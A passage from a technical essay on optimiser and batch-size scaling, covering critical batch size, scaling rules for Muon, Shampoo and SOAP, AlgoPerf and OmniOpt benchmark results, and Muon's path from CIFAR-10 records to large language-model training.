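For a training run of 1.7 billion tokens, the formula gives a batch size of about 0.5 million tokens. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it gives about 52 million. That is the right order of magnitude, since DeepSeek used batches of up to 94.4 million tokens. The agreement is reassuring but not a real test of the formula, because it involves extrapolating far beyond small experiments.

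The critical batch size also changes during a language-model run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. In both models it followed much the same pattern, starting near zero, rising quickly and then levelling off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training gave the smaller model a slightly better loss than its original run, with 43% fewer steps.

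The largest useful batch depends on the model as well as the data. Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models on seven image and text datasets, tuning the learning rate and usually the momentum separately for each batch size. In every combination they tested, doubling the batch at first halved the number of steps needed, then gave diminishing returns, and finally made no difference. The batch sizes at which these changes occurred varied greatly. ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than a VGG network on the same images, and a transformer could use much larger ones than an LSTM on the same text.

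They found no evidence that large batches make the final network worse, which was a common worry at the time. On ImageNet, however, batches over 16,384 needed label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the labels. Without it, the network overfitted, apparently because large batches lack the noise that helps prevent overfitting with small ones.

The best learning rates in these experiments didn't consistently follow either the linear or the square-root rule, and in some cases they fell as the batch grew. McCandlish and colleagues found that the best learning rate for SGD was at first proportional to $B$, as their theory predicts, but for Adam and RMSProp it grew as $B^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task.

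The optimiser also affects how large a batch is useful. Shallue and colleagues found that momentum made SGD no faster at small batch sizes, but let it make use of much larger ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found that the critical batch size was larger still for Adam and for K-FAC, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss.

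### Hundreds of scaling rules for Muon

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested whether any scaling rule works on both images and text. They used the matrix-based optimiser Muon, together with AdamW for the weights that Muon doesn't handle. When the batch grows by a factor of $\kappa$, two standard kinds of theory give different advice for Muon:

- One tries to keep the path of the weights the same for a given amount of data. It leads to the linear rule, with the momentum $\mu$ changed to $\mu^\kappa$.
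- The other minimises an upper limit on how far the run ends from a solution. For a fixed amount of data $\tau$, this limit has the form $c_1 B/(\tau\gamma) + c_2\gamma$, where the step size $\gamma$ is the learning rate times the weight decay. The first term is the cost of taking too few or too small steps, and the second is the cost of steps that are too large. The sum is smallest at $\gamma = \sqrt{c_1B/(c_2\tau)}$, which is the square-root rule.

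Dang and colleagues then considered many more rules than these two. Each learning rate and weight decay could stay fixed, grow with the square root of the batch size, or grow linearly with it. Each momentum or averaging coefficient could stay fixed or change so that the optimiser's memory covered the same amount of data. These choices gave 216 rules for the language model and 648 for the image network, where they scaled one more weight decay separately.

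The image network was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-5M, which contains millions of machine-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. It saw each picture only once, so the results reflect optimisation and not memorisation. The language model had about 85 million weights in the layers trained with Muon, and each run used 1.7 billion tokens. All settings were tuned at a small batch size (256 images or 128,000 tokens), and every rule was then applied to larger batches.

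| | ResNet on CIFAR-5M | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for the learning rates | square root | leave unchanged |
| Best rule for Muon's weight decay | leave unchanged | linear |
| Best rule for AdamW's $\beta_2$ | leave unchanged | same memory in tokens |
| Muon's momentum and AdamW's $\beta_1$ | leave unchanged | leave unchanged |

On CIFAR-5M, the square-root rule worked very well, with a loss within 0.006 of what full retuning achieved. On the language model, from 1 million tokens per batch, both theoretical rules did worse than changing nothing, so using a scaling rule worked out on the image network would have made the language model worse. On CIFAR-5M, the rule that worked best for the language model was no better than changing nothing.

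Even for the language model alone, no single rule was best. At 256,000 and 512,000 tokens per batch, the best rules scaled the learning rates with the square root of the batch size. At 1 and 2 million, they kept the learning rates fixed and raised the weight decay. The critical batch size for this amount of data is about half a million tokens by the fitted formula above, so the switch comes roughly where the best learning rate should stop growing under McCandlish's theory. This may be a coincidence, since that theory is about SGD. Dang and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may also have differed because the image network was much closer to the point where it would stop improving.

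### The noisy quadratic model

To understand these failures, Dang and colleagues used a simple model that Zhang, Li and colleagues had introduced in 2019. The loss is a bowl with a different curvature $h_i$ in each direction, and the gradient has random noise of variance $c_i/B$:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2, \qquad \hat g_i = h_i\theta_i + \sqrt{c_i/B}\; z_i$$

where $z_i$ is a standard normal random number. In one dimension, Muon amounts to taking a step of fixed size $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of the averaged gradient. How far it gets depends on how often that sign is right. At a distance $w$ from the minimum, the average sign is

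$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(h w\sqrt{\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}\cdot\frac{B}{2c}}\right)$$

The error function erf is nearly proportional to its argument when the argument is small, and levels off at 1. Now make the batch 16 times as large, which multiplies the argument by 4 and leaves a sixteenth as many steps:

- In a noisy, flat direction, the argument might go from 0.05 to 0.2, and the average sign from 0.06 to 0.22. Each step achieves about four times as much, so the learning rate should rise by a factor of 4 to make up for the lost steps. This is the square-root rule.
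- In a sharply curved direction with little noise, the argument might go from 2 to 8. The sign was already right almost every time, so each step achieves no more than before, and the learning rate should rise by a factor of 16. This is the linear rule.

What matters is the ratio $h_i^2/c_i$. A real network has directions of both kinds, and a single learning rate can't follow both rules.

Dang and colleagues checked this on the real language model. They took checkpoints from a run with 128,000 tokens per batch and continued training with the equivalent of 2 million tokens per batch, using the square-root rule. As expected, the loss was higher than in the original run. They then repeated this but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved directions, out of about 85 million. For checkpoints from the first three quarters of the run, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the increase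 in loss over the next 8% of training. Keeping the small-batch updates in 768 random directions instead changed the increase by at most 3%.

This is strong evidence that a few sharp directions cause much of the problem, at least soon after the switch. It doesn't show how to fix the final loss. Keeping the sharp directions had no significant effect for checkpoints near the end of training. The experiment also selected directions only by curvature and didn't measure their noise.

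### SOAP up to 1 million tokens, Shampoo at 2 million

Since no rule was reliable, Dang and colleagues compared optimisers by retuning each one at every batch size. They tested Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo in the same language-model set-up. SOAP and Shampoo, like Muon, work on whole matrices. SOAP had the lowest loss from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens but 0.0037 higher at 2 million.

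Those last two gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. The reversal between SOAP and Shampoo is more convincing because it is larger and appeared again when Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with HyperBall, a method that keeps the size of each weight matrix constant. With HyperBall, a variant of SOAP led at batch sizes up to 1 million tokens, though its lead at 1 million was only about 0.0003, and Shampoo led at 2 million.

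The noisy quadratic model shows how such a reversal can happen even with perfect tuning. Unlike SGD, Newton's method divides the step in each direction by its curvature. In a simple example, one direction has curvature 1 and no noise, and another has curvature 0.01 and a lot of noise. At the same learning rate, Newton's method moves towards the minimum equally fast in both, while SGD is 100 times slower in the flat one. But Newton's method also multiplies the noise in the flat direction by 100, which can make it worse than SGD when batches are small. Larger batches mean less noise and fewer steps, so fast progress in every direction matters more.

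Dang and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently large amount of data, there is a two-dimensional problem on which SGD does better than Newton's method with a batch size of one but worse when all the data is in one batch. This holds even if both use the best possible learning rate and momentum. The proof shows only that such problems exist, and doesn't establish that the same mechanism explains the difference between SOAP and Shampoo.

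It is unclear which side of the crossover a production run would be on. In this experiment, a batch of 2 million tokens leaves only about 800 steps and is about four times the critical batch size from the fitted formula. DeepSeek's largest batch is less than twice the critical size for its much longer run. If the ratio of batch size to critical size determines the ranking, DeepSeek's run is closest to the test at 1 million tokens, where SOAP was still ahead. If the absolute batch size or the number of steps matters more, the small experiment gives little evidence about which optimiser DeepSeek should use.

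## AlgoPerf, where ResNet-50 is one of nine training tasks

LARS and LAMB looked better than older optimisers until Nado's group tuned the older ones with the same care. The AlgoPerf benchmark is meant to prevent such mistakes. It gives every optimiser the same networks, hardware and tuning budget, and measures how long each takes to reach a fixed target on several very different tasks. Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser, won the main part of the first competition, but it and nine of the other ten entries did not reliably reach the target on ResNet-50.

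### Shampoo and its relatives

Adam and Adagrad rescale each weight's gradient separately. Adagrad has a stronger "full-matrix" version that also uses the correlations between the gradients of different weights. For a network with $d$ weights and gradient vector $g$, it sums the matrices $gg^\top$ over all steps so far to get $H$, then steps along $H^{-1/2}g$. Multiplying by $H^{-1/2}$ can rotate the gradient as well as stretch it, so this version can handle a long valley in the loss that runs diagonally to the weight axes. However, $H$ has $d^2$ entries, and computing $H^{-1/2}$ takes about $d^3$ operations, which is infeasible for a neural network.

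Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, found a cheaper approximation. (The name is a joke about "preconditioning", the term for multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step.) If a layer's weights form an $m\times n$ matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, Shampoo keeps one matrix $L$ for the rows and one matrix $R$ for the columns. Each step updates both and then the weights:

$$L \leftarrow L + GG^\top, \qquad R \leftarrow R + G^\top G, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

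An entry of $L$ measures how strongly the gradients of two rows vary together, and $R$ does the same for columns. To see what the update does, suppose there has been only one gradient, with singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$. Then $L^{-1/4} = U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top$ and $R^{-1/4} = V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top$, and the step is

$$U\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top = UV^\top$$

The sizes $\Sigma$ cancel, as the size of a steady gradient does in Adam, so the layer moves equally far along each of the gradient's main directions. (Muon computes approximately $UV^\top$ from the momentum, without storing $L$ and $R$.)

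The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 × 1,000 weights. Full-matrix Adagrad would need a matrix with about four trillion entries for this layer, whereas $L$ and $R$ together have 5.2 million. Computing the roots still takes about $m^3+n^3$ operations. Gupta and colleagues, whose first tests included networks for CIFAR images, reported that a step took about as long as with SGD. On larger models, Anil, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* that computing the roots could take up to 100 times as long as the rest of the step.

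Anil's group made Shampoo practical mainly in two ways. They recomputed the roots only once every few hundred steps, which hardly affected accuracy. They also used blocking, which cuts a large weight matrix into $k\times k$ blocks and treats each as a separate layer. There are $mn/k^2$ blocks, each needing two roots that take about $k^3$ operations apiece, so the total is about $2mnk$. Halving the block size therefore halves the work, but the optimiser ignores correlations between blocks. *Error Feedback Can Accurately Compress Preconditioners* (2023) reports that training a ResNet-18 on ImageNet was three times slower with blocks of 8,192 than with the default of 128.

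Another common addition is grafting, which takes the direction of the step from Shampoo and its length from a familiar optimiser. If $s$ is Shampoo's step for a layer and $a$ is the step Adam would take, the layer moves by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert}\,s$$

People can then reuse a learning rate schedule that already works for Adam.

SOAP, by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues, uses Shampoo's two matrices to choose new axes for each layer and then runs Adam along those axes, so Adam's running averages can change at every step even if the axes are updated only occasionally.

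K-FAC used two small matrices per layer before Shampoo did. It approximates the Fisher matrix, which measures curvature using the network's own predicted probabilities. Its code must be adapted to each type of layer, whereas Shampoo needs only the gradients. K-FAC's early results on ResNet-50 were disappointing. Jimmy Ba and colleagues tested a distributed version in 2017, but only on one machine with eight GPUs. Kazuki Osawa's group scaled it up much further in 2019 but, according to Anil and colleagues, still got lower accuracy than ordinary optimisers, even after changing the network and the data augmentation.

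Shampoo did better on the same network. Using batches of about 32,000 images, Anil's group reached MLPerf's target of 75.9% in 1,729 steps. The baseline was strong, since the best LARS recipe and the SGD that Nado's group tuned to match it had both needed 2,512 steps. Shampoo's speedup was 1.45 times in steps but only about 1.15 times in time. The gain varied a lot between tasks. With Shampoo, a translation transformer needed 50% fewer steps and 45% less time than with Adam, while BERT needed 16% fewer steps and 4% less time than with LAMB.

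*A Distributed Data-Parallel PyTorch Implementation of the Distributed Shampoo Optimizer* (Shi, Lee and colleagues at Meta, 2023) reduced the overhead by splitting the matrices among the GPUs. Each GPU computes the steps for some of the blocks and sends them to the other GPUs. A step then takes at most 10% longer than with an optimiser like Adam. On ResNet-50, Shampoo reached the same accuracy in 60 epochs as SGD with Nesterov momentum did in 90, and was 1.35 times faster in wall-clock time.

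### Rules and scoring

All of these speedups were reported by people who developed or implemented Shampoo and who chose the settings for both Shampoo and the optimizer it was compared with. AlgoPerf, which George Dahl and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes that choice. It is run by MLCommons, the organisation behind MLPerf. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results of the first competition.

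AlgoPerf's first round had eight tasks, all run on machines with eight V100 GPUs. Two were ImageNet classification, one with a ResNet-50 and one with a vision transformer. The others were recognising speech (with two networks), translating text, predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting properties of molecules. The second round added a ninth task, training a language model. Each task has a target score on validation data and a time limit, which for ResNet-50 was 17.5 hours. Entrants supply the update rule, its starting state, a way of selecting data and a batch size for each task. They can't change the network or the loss, so Jordan's whitening layer would be against the rules.

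The competition had two tuning rules:

- Under *external tuning*, entrants provide a list or range of settings, which must be the same for all tasks. The organisers try five settings per task and count only the fastest successful run. They repeat this five times with different seeds and take the median.
- Under *self-tuning*, an entry gets one run per seed. It either uses a single setting for every task or adjusts its settings while the clock is running. The time limit was three times as long.

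The organisers also sampled variants of the known tasks after the deadline, to discourage entrants from fitting their methods to those tasks. One variant was a ResNet-50 with a different initial scale in its batch normalisation. An entry that failed on a variant also lost its score on the original task.

The final score comes from a "performance profile". For every factor $\tau$ between 1 and 4, one counts the share of tasks on which an entry reached the target within $\tau$ times the fastest entry's time. The score is the average of that share over the whole range. This means that a task on which an entry took $r$ times as long as the fastest contributes

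$$\frac{4-r}{3} \quad\text{if } r\le 4, \qquad 0 \quad\text{otherwise or if it missed the target,}$$

and the score is the mean over all tasks. Suppose there are only two entries and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 10 hours | 10 hours | missed | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 |
| Entry B | 15 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours | (0.83 + 0.67 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 |

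B wins even though it was slower on both tasks that A completed. The scoring strongly rewards reliability, since missing a target counts the same as taking four times as long as the fastest entry.

### The first competition

There were eighteen entries, counting different versions of the same method separately. Scoring them took about 4,000 training runs and 49,000 hours on the eight-GPU machines. Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Distributed Shampoo, entered by the Meta team, came first under external tuning with a score of 0.778. Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.708 and Generalized Adam third with 0.638. The baseline, AdamW with Nesterov momentum (NAdamW), scored 0.571.

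The table shows the time to the target as a share of the time limit:

| Task | NAdamW baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Fastest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on adverts | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 (Shampoo) |
| MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 (two entries) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | missed | missed | 0.97 (Generalized Adam) |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.43 (Shampoo) |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.71 (Amos) |
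| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 (Amos) |
| Molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 (CASPR) |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.33 (Schedule-Free AdamW) |

Shampoo took 28% less time than the baseline on average, a speedup of 1.39 times. The saving varied widely, from 5% on one of the speech tasks to 57% on molecules. Kasimbeg and colleagues treated a missed target as if the entry had finished exactly at the time limit, so ResNet-50 went into the average as a tie between Shampoo and the baseline. Without ResNet-50, the average saving would be about 32%.

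Shampoo was only about 2% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW by average time. CASPR, an optimiser related to Shampoo, came third by average time, but it had valid results on only four of the eight tasks and ranked eighth by score. The ranking was still fairly robust. When Kasimbeg and colleagues dropped each task in turn, Shampoo lost first place only without the molecular task.

Only Generalized Adam reached the ResNet-50 target in at least three of the five repetitions, and it used 97% of the time allowed. This is surprising because ResNet-50 is the most studied network in the competition. Kasimbeg and colleagues note that the organisers set its target the same way as the others, by tuning standard optimisers within a chosen range of settings. They suggest that this range may have suited ResNet-50 especially well because the network is so familiar. The target would then be unusually hard for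 an entry whose five settings also had to work for speech and translation.

The failures on ResNet-50 were mostly narrow. Shampoo, the baseline and a third entry each reached the target of 77.4% accuracy in at least one repetition and fell just short in the rest. MLPerf's target was lower, at 75.9%. On the ResNet-50 variant, the target was 76.5%, and five entries reached it, including Shampoo. These results don't contradict the speedup that Shi and colleagues found with settings chosen for this network and a different accuracy to match.

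Generalized Adam may also have succeeded because it was the only entry that could switch to SGD, which often does well on ResNets. Its range of settings covered AdamW, NAdamW, and SGD with or without momentum. Kasimbeg and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and confirming it would require checking the winning settings.

Self-tuning was much harder. Schedule-Free AdamW, by Aaron Defazio and colleagues, was the only entry to beat the baseline, with a score of 0.854 against 0.819 and about 8% less time. Most optimisers need a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, so one must know in advance when training will end. Schedule-Free replaces this with averaging. It keeps a fast-moving copy of the weights $z$ and a running average $x$ of that copy, and computes gradients at a point in between:

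$$y_t = (1-\beta)\,x_t + \beta\, z_t$$

The average $x$ is the network one actually uses. With its single setting, the method was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, although the baseline had five attempts at each.

Two of the worst self-tuning entries used a "learned" optimiser, a small neural network that computes the updates. They are relevant to scale because its developer had trained this network on small tasks. It missed the targets on both ImageNet networks and one speech network, and failed with an error on the advert task. On average it took more than two and a half times as long as the baseline.

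Because the scores depend on time, they also depend on software. Entrants could use either the JAX or the PyTorch programming framework, and at first, the same training could be more than 60% slower in PyTorch. The organisers reduced the difference to about 12% or less before the competition.

### The second round

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round with 13 entries, all under self-tuning rules. The round used four A100 GPUs, a shorter time limit and the new language-model task. Schedule-Free AdamW won again, with a score of 0.568, but the winning PyTorch version missed three of the nine targets, including the one for the language model. The JAX version reached the language-model target easily but missed others and came fifth.

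The runner-up, with a score of 0.519, was in effect AdamW. Its entrants submitted AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. They set the phase-in to 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average had little influence. A version with a sensible phase-in came twelfth overall but did better on the language model, where it tied for the fastest time at 27% of the time limit, compared with 38% for the runner-up.

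No entry reached the ResNet-50 target this time. The first version of Schedule-Free lost a lot of accuracy there because of a problem with batch normalisation. During testing, batch normalisation uses averages recorded during training instead of the current batch's mean and variance. Schedule-Free trains at $y$ but tests at $x$, so the recorded averages belonged to slightly different weights. The developers fixed this by running an extra forward pass at $x$ on every third step to record the right averages. Training then became stable, but the results still missed the target.

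The fault is weak evidence about how Schedule-Free performs on language models, since transformers usually don't use batch normalisation, but it shows that a ResNet-50 result can depend on a detail unrelated to the quality of the optimiser's steps. Software was again a problem too. On ResNet-50, PyTorch entries took 2.4 to 2.8 times as long per step as the JAX baseline, for reasons the organisers are still investigating. When Kasimbeg and colleagues relaxed all targets by 10% (to about 70% accuracy for ResNet-50), six of the seven JAX entries reached the ResNet-50 target and none of the six PyTorch entries did. The JAX entries had also missed the full target, so slow software can't fully explain the failures.

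Muon's PyTorch version ranked sixth by time and its JAX version tenth. Ranking by steps instead moved each up only one place, though this is slightly unfair to optimisers with slow steps, because an entry that ran out of time still counts as a failure, however few steps it had taken. The PyTorch version rose to fourth when the targets were relaxed by 10%, and to first when they were relaxed by 12%. It evidently made fast progress but often stalled or ran out of time just short of the target.

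Comparing the two Muon versions also shows how much engineering affects the score. The JAX version repeats Muon's matrix arithmetic on every GPU, while the PyTorch version divides it among them. The JAX entry scored 0.285. Switching to PyTorch added 0.012, and dividing up the arithmetic added another 0.017. Better settings then added 0.109, nearly four times the first two gains combined.

### One setting for everything, or one for each task

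Kasimbeg and colleagues then measured directly how much settings matter. They ran 100 random settings of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. Their score here is the time limit divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. For runs that missed the target, they extrapolated when those runs would have reached it. The fourth optimiser, DiLoCo, takes a series of ordinary AdamW steps, then treats the total change in the weights as the gradient for an outer step with momentum.

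| Optimiser | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 66% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 42% |

By this score, Muon is about 6% slower than NAdamW when all tasks share one setting, but 31% faster when each task has its own. Muon's sixth place therefore mostly reflects the rule that one setting must serve every task, from speech to molecules. Nobody who trains a large language model works under that rule, because they can choose settings for language models alone, although they can't afford 100 attempts at full size. The column with separate settings is probably the better guide for them, though the best of 100 runs is partly due to luck and some of the times are extrapolations.

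The experiment also shows why sharing a setting across tasks hurts performance so much. The learning rate and momentum mattered most for nearly every optimiser, and their best values varied between tasks. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for the two speech networks barely overlapped, even though both train on the same recordings.

DiLoCo had the smallest share of settings that did very badly, at 1%, compared with 70% for NAdamW. These failure rates don't show which optimiser is easier to tune, because the learning rates tried for DiLoCo spanned a factor of about 3, while those for NAdamW spanned a factor of 500. A narrow range around good values will naturally contain few bad ones.

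### Whether rankings agree between tasks

AlgoPerf combines its tasks into one score, which doesn't show whether a ranking of optimisers on images predicts their ranking on text. Checking this requires testing many optimisers on both, as *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does. It trained language models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters with 24 optimisers, and tested many of the same optimisers on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The image networks were a ResNet-50, the vision transformer DeiT-S, and CAFormer-S12, which combines convolution with attention.

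A rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The scores that Li and colleagues published give the following values:

| Compared with the 1-billion-parameter language model | Optimisers in both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 18 | −0.4 |
| DeiT-S on CIFAR-100 | 18 | 0.0 |
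| CAFormer-S12 on CIFAR-100 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 60-million-parameter language model, same kind of training | 22 | 0.6 |
| 1-billion-parameter language model, different text and much longer passages | 12 | −0.1 |

With 18 optimisers, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.47 or below about −0.47. The correlation of −0.4 therefore doesn't prove that ResNet-50 is misleading, but there is no sign that it helps. AdaBelief, a variant of Adam, came first on ResNet-50 with 80.5% accuracy and second to last on the 1-billion-parameter language model. Muon was slightly worse than AdamW on ResNet-50 (75.3% against 75.6%), so someone choosing between them on that task would have picked AdamW, but Muon was five points better on DeiT-S and clearly better on the language model.

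Results on a very small language model best predicted results on a language model with 17 times as many parameters. This suggests that the kind of task matters more than model size, at least over this range.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution about all of these results. For that comparison, Li and colleagues trained on a different collection of web text, used passages of 32,000 tokens instead of 256, and added weight decay and gradient clipping. The ranking of these twelve optimisers changed almost completely. APOLLO, which saves memory by storing compressed averages, went from first to last, while SOAP rose from fifth to first and AdamW from eighth to second. In a separate test that aimed to change only passage length, APOLLO's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 13.5 to 35.4, while AdamW's rose only from 14.5 to 21.9.

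The correlation between optimisers' rankings on ResNet-50 and on language models even depends on the language-model recipe. For the ten optimisers with results both on ResNet-50 and with the long passages on a standard transformer, the rank correlation is about +0.5. Ten are too few to establish a real relationship, but this recipe is closer to how companies train language models, so the −0.4 could easily be a product of the simpler recipe. Many of the optimisers also differ by very little, and small differences can reorder a ranking without mattering in practice.

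SOAP had the lowest perplexity in seven of the eight combinations of architecture and size that Li and colleagues tested with long passages. On the 1-billion-parameter model, however, its own arithmetic took 1.37 seconds per step and its stored matrices took up 29 gigabytes, compared with 0.02 seconds and 5 gigabytes for AdamW. Li and colleagues timed the optimisers in isolation, so these times don't measure how much SOAP would slow training as a whole.

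Large differences between optimisers are more consistent. *Evolution of Optimization Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 23 optimisers on a ResNet, a vision transformer and a small Llama language model. SGD, the traditional choice for ResNets, failed completely on the language model.

### What AlgoPerf leaves out

AlgoPerf fixes the networks, most of which people developed with SGD or Adam, so entrants can't make small changes to a network that would help a different optimiser. Entrants also know the target and time limit for each task in advance, which nobody does on a new problem. The machines have only four or eight GPUs, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an optimiser can use the very large batches of a big cluster.

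AlgoPerf's largest omission is model size. In the second round, the language-model task allows at most 13.3 hours on four A100s. At a steady $10^{14}$ operations per second for each GPU, that is about $2\times10^{19}$ operations. This limit is six times the ResNet-50 run estimated at the start, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 500,000 times as many operations as the limit allows. AlgoPerf also trains each network at only one size, so its results provide no trend to extrapolate to larger models. OmniOpt varies the size, but only up to 1 billion parameters.

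AlgoPerf's measured times could even understate how well matrix-based optimisers would do on large models. In a layer with $n\times n$ weights, computing the gradient takes about $6Bn^2$ operations for a batch of $B$ tokens, while computing the matrix roots takes a multiple of $n^3$. The ratio of the optimiser's arithmetic to the gradient's is therefore proportional to $n/B$. From a small language model to a production model, $n$ typically grows about tenfold, but $B$ can grow a hundredfold or more. The optimiser's arithmetic should then take up a smaller part of each step, provided that engineers can divide it among thousands of chips without losing the time saved to communication. The number of steps an optimiser saves could still shrink as models grow, and only training at several sizes can show whether it does.

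## Muon, from a CIFAR-10 record to trillion-parameter language models

Companies have trained some of the largest open language models with Muon, although it came only sixth in AlgoPerf's second round. Keller Jordan developed it in 2024 while trying to lower his own CIFAR-10 record, then tried it on a small language model. By mid-2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Muon is the strongest example of a training method that started on small images and reached production, although it needed several additions first.

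### One step of Muon

Muon begins like SGD with momentum. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, it keeps a running sum $M \leftarrow \mu M + G$, usually with $\mu = 0.95$, and computes the Nesterov version $G + \mu M$. If the singular value decomposition of this matrix is $USV^\top$, Muon replaces it with a matrix close to $UV^\top$. As in the Shampoo example, this keeps the main directions and makes their strengths, the singular values in $S$, roughly equal.

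Computing the decomposition at every step would be far too slow. Muon instead uses a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications and works in a fast 16-bit number format. It divides the momentum matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats the following five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X, \qquad a=3.4445,\; b=-4.7750,\; c=2.0315$$

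If $X = USV^\top$, then $XX^\top = US^2U^\top$, and the new matrix is $U(aS+bS^3+cS^5)V^\top$. The directions stay the same, and each singular value $s$ becomes $as+bs^3+cs^5$. Here is what happens to four of them:

| Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
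| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The largest value is 500 times the smallest at the start and only 1.6 times the smallest at the end. By design, the values never settle at 1. Small values grow by a factor of about 3.4 per iteration. The coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5 would make the values converge to 1, but they only double small values per iteration, so 0.01 would still be at 0.31 after five iterations. Jordan's group found that errors of up to about 0.3 in the final values did no harm.

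As with Shampoo, the extra arithmetic matters less as the batch grows. For an $n\times m$ matrix with $m \le n$ and a batch of $B$ tokens, five iterations take at most $5m/B$ times as many operations as computing the gradient. For a small language model with $m = 768$ and half a million tokens per batch, this bound is 0.7%. In a mixture-of-experts model, $B$ counts only the tokens that reach a given expert. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch sends about 1.5 million tokens to each expert on average, so the overhead would be about 1% for a matrix whose smaller side is 3,000.

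Muon trains only the matrices inside the network, which can include convolutions if each filter is treated as one row of a matrix. AdamW trains the biases, the normalisation layers, the embedding and the last layer. The embedding and last layer are also matrices, but Jordan's group found that transformers do better when AdamW trains them. This fits the earlier experiments on SGD and Adam, in which Adam's separate step sizes helped most in these two layers.

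It is less clear why equal singular values should help. Jordan's group observed that a few directions usually dominate the momentum matrices of transformers, and suspected that the weak directions also matter for learning. But *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) reports that random or inverted singular values work just as well. If that holds generally, making the singular values equal can't be essential to Muon's performance.

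### From CIFAR-10 to the NanoGPT speedrun

Muon lowered the record time for reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100, according to *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a 1.27x speedup over a recipe that people had been refining for years.

The idea of using a Newton-Schulz iteration came from a theoretical paper on Shampoo by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, but the CIFAR-10 contest also shaped the method. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the choices that came out of the contest: applying momentum before the iteration instead of after it, using a fifth-degree polynomial, choosing coefficients for which the iteration doesn't converge, and computing in 16 bits.

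These details may have decided whether the idea worked. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had already equalised the singular values of gradients in 2022, but they applied momentum afterwards and computed the full singular value decomposition. Well-tuned SGD beat the method in their best set-up, so someone judging the idea by that result would have dropped it.

Jordan's next test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest hosted in the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository. Entrants train a language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on held-out web text is at most 3.28. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The rules are loose:

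- Entrants can't change the stream of training or validation text, but may change the network, the optimiser, the batch size and the length of the passages.
- The average loss over several runs must be at most 3.28, with enough runs to make a false claim unlikely (p < 0.01). Entries that only speed up the software don't need this test.
- The clock leaves out compiling the program and a warm-up on dummy data. Extra compiler settings that save a few seconds are not allowed.

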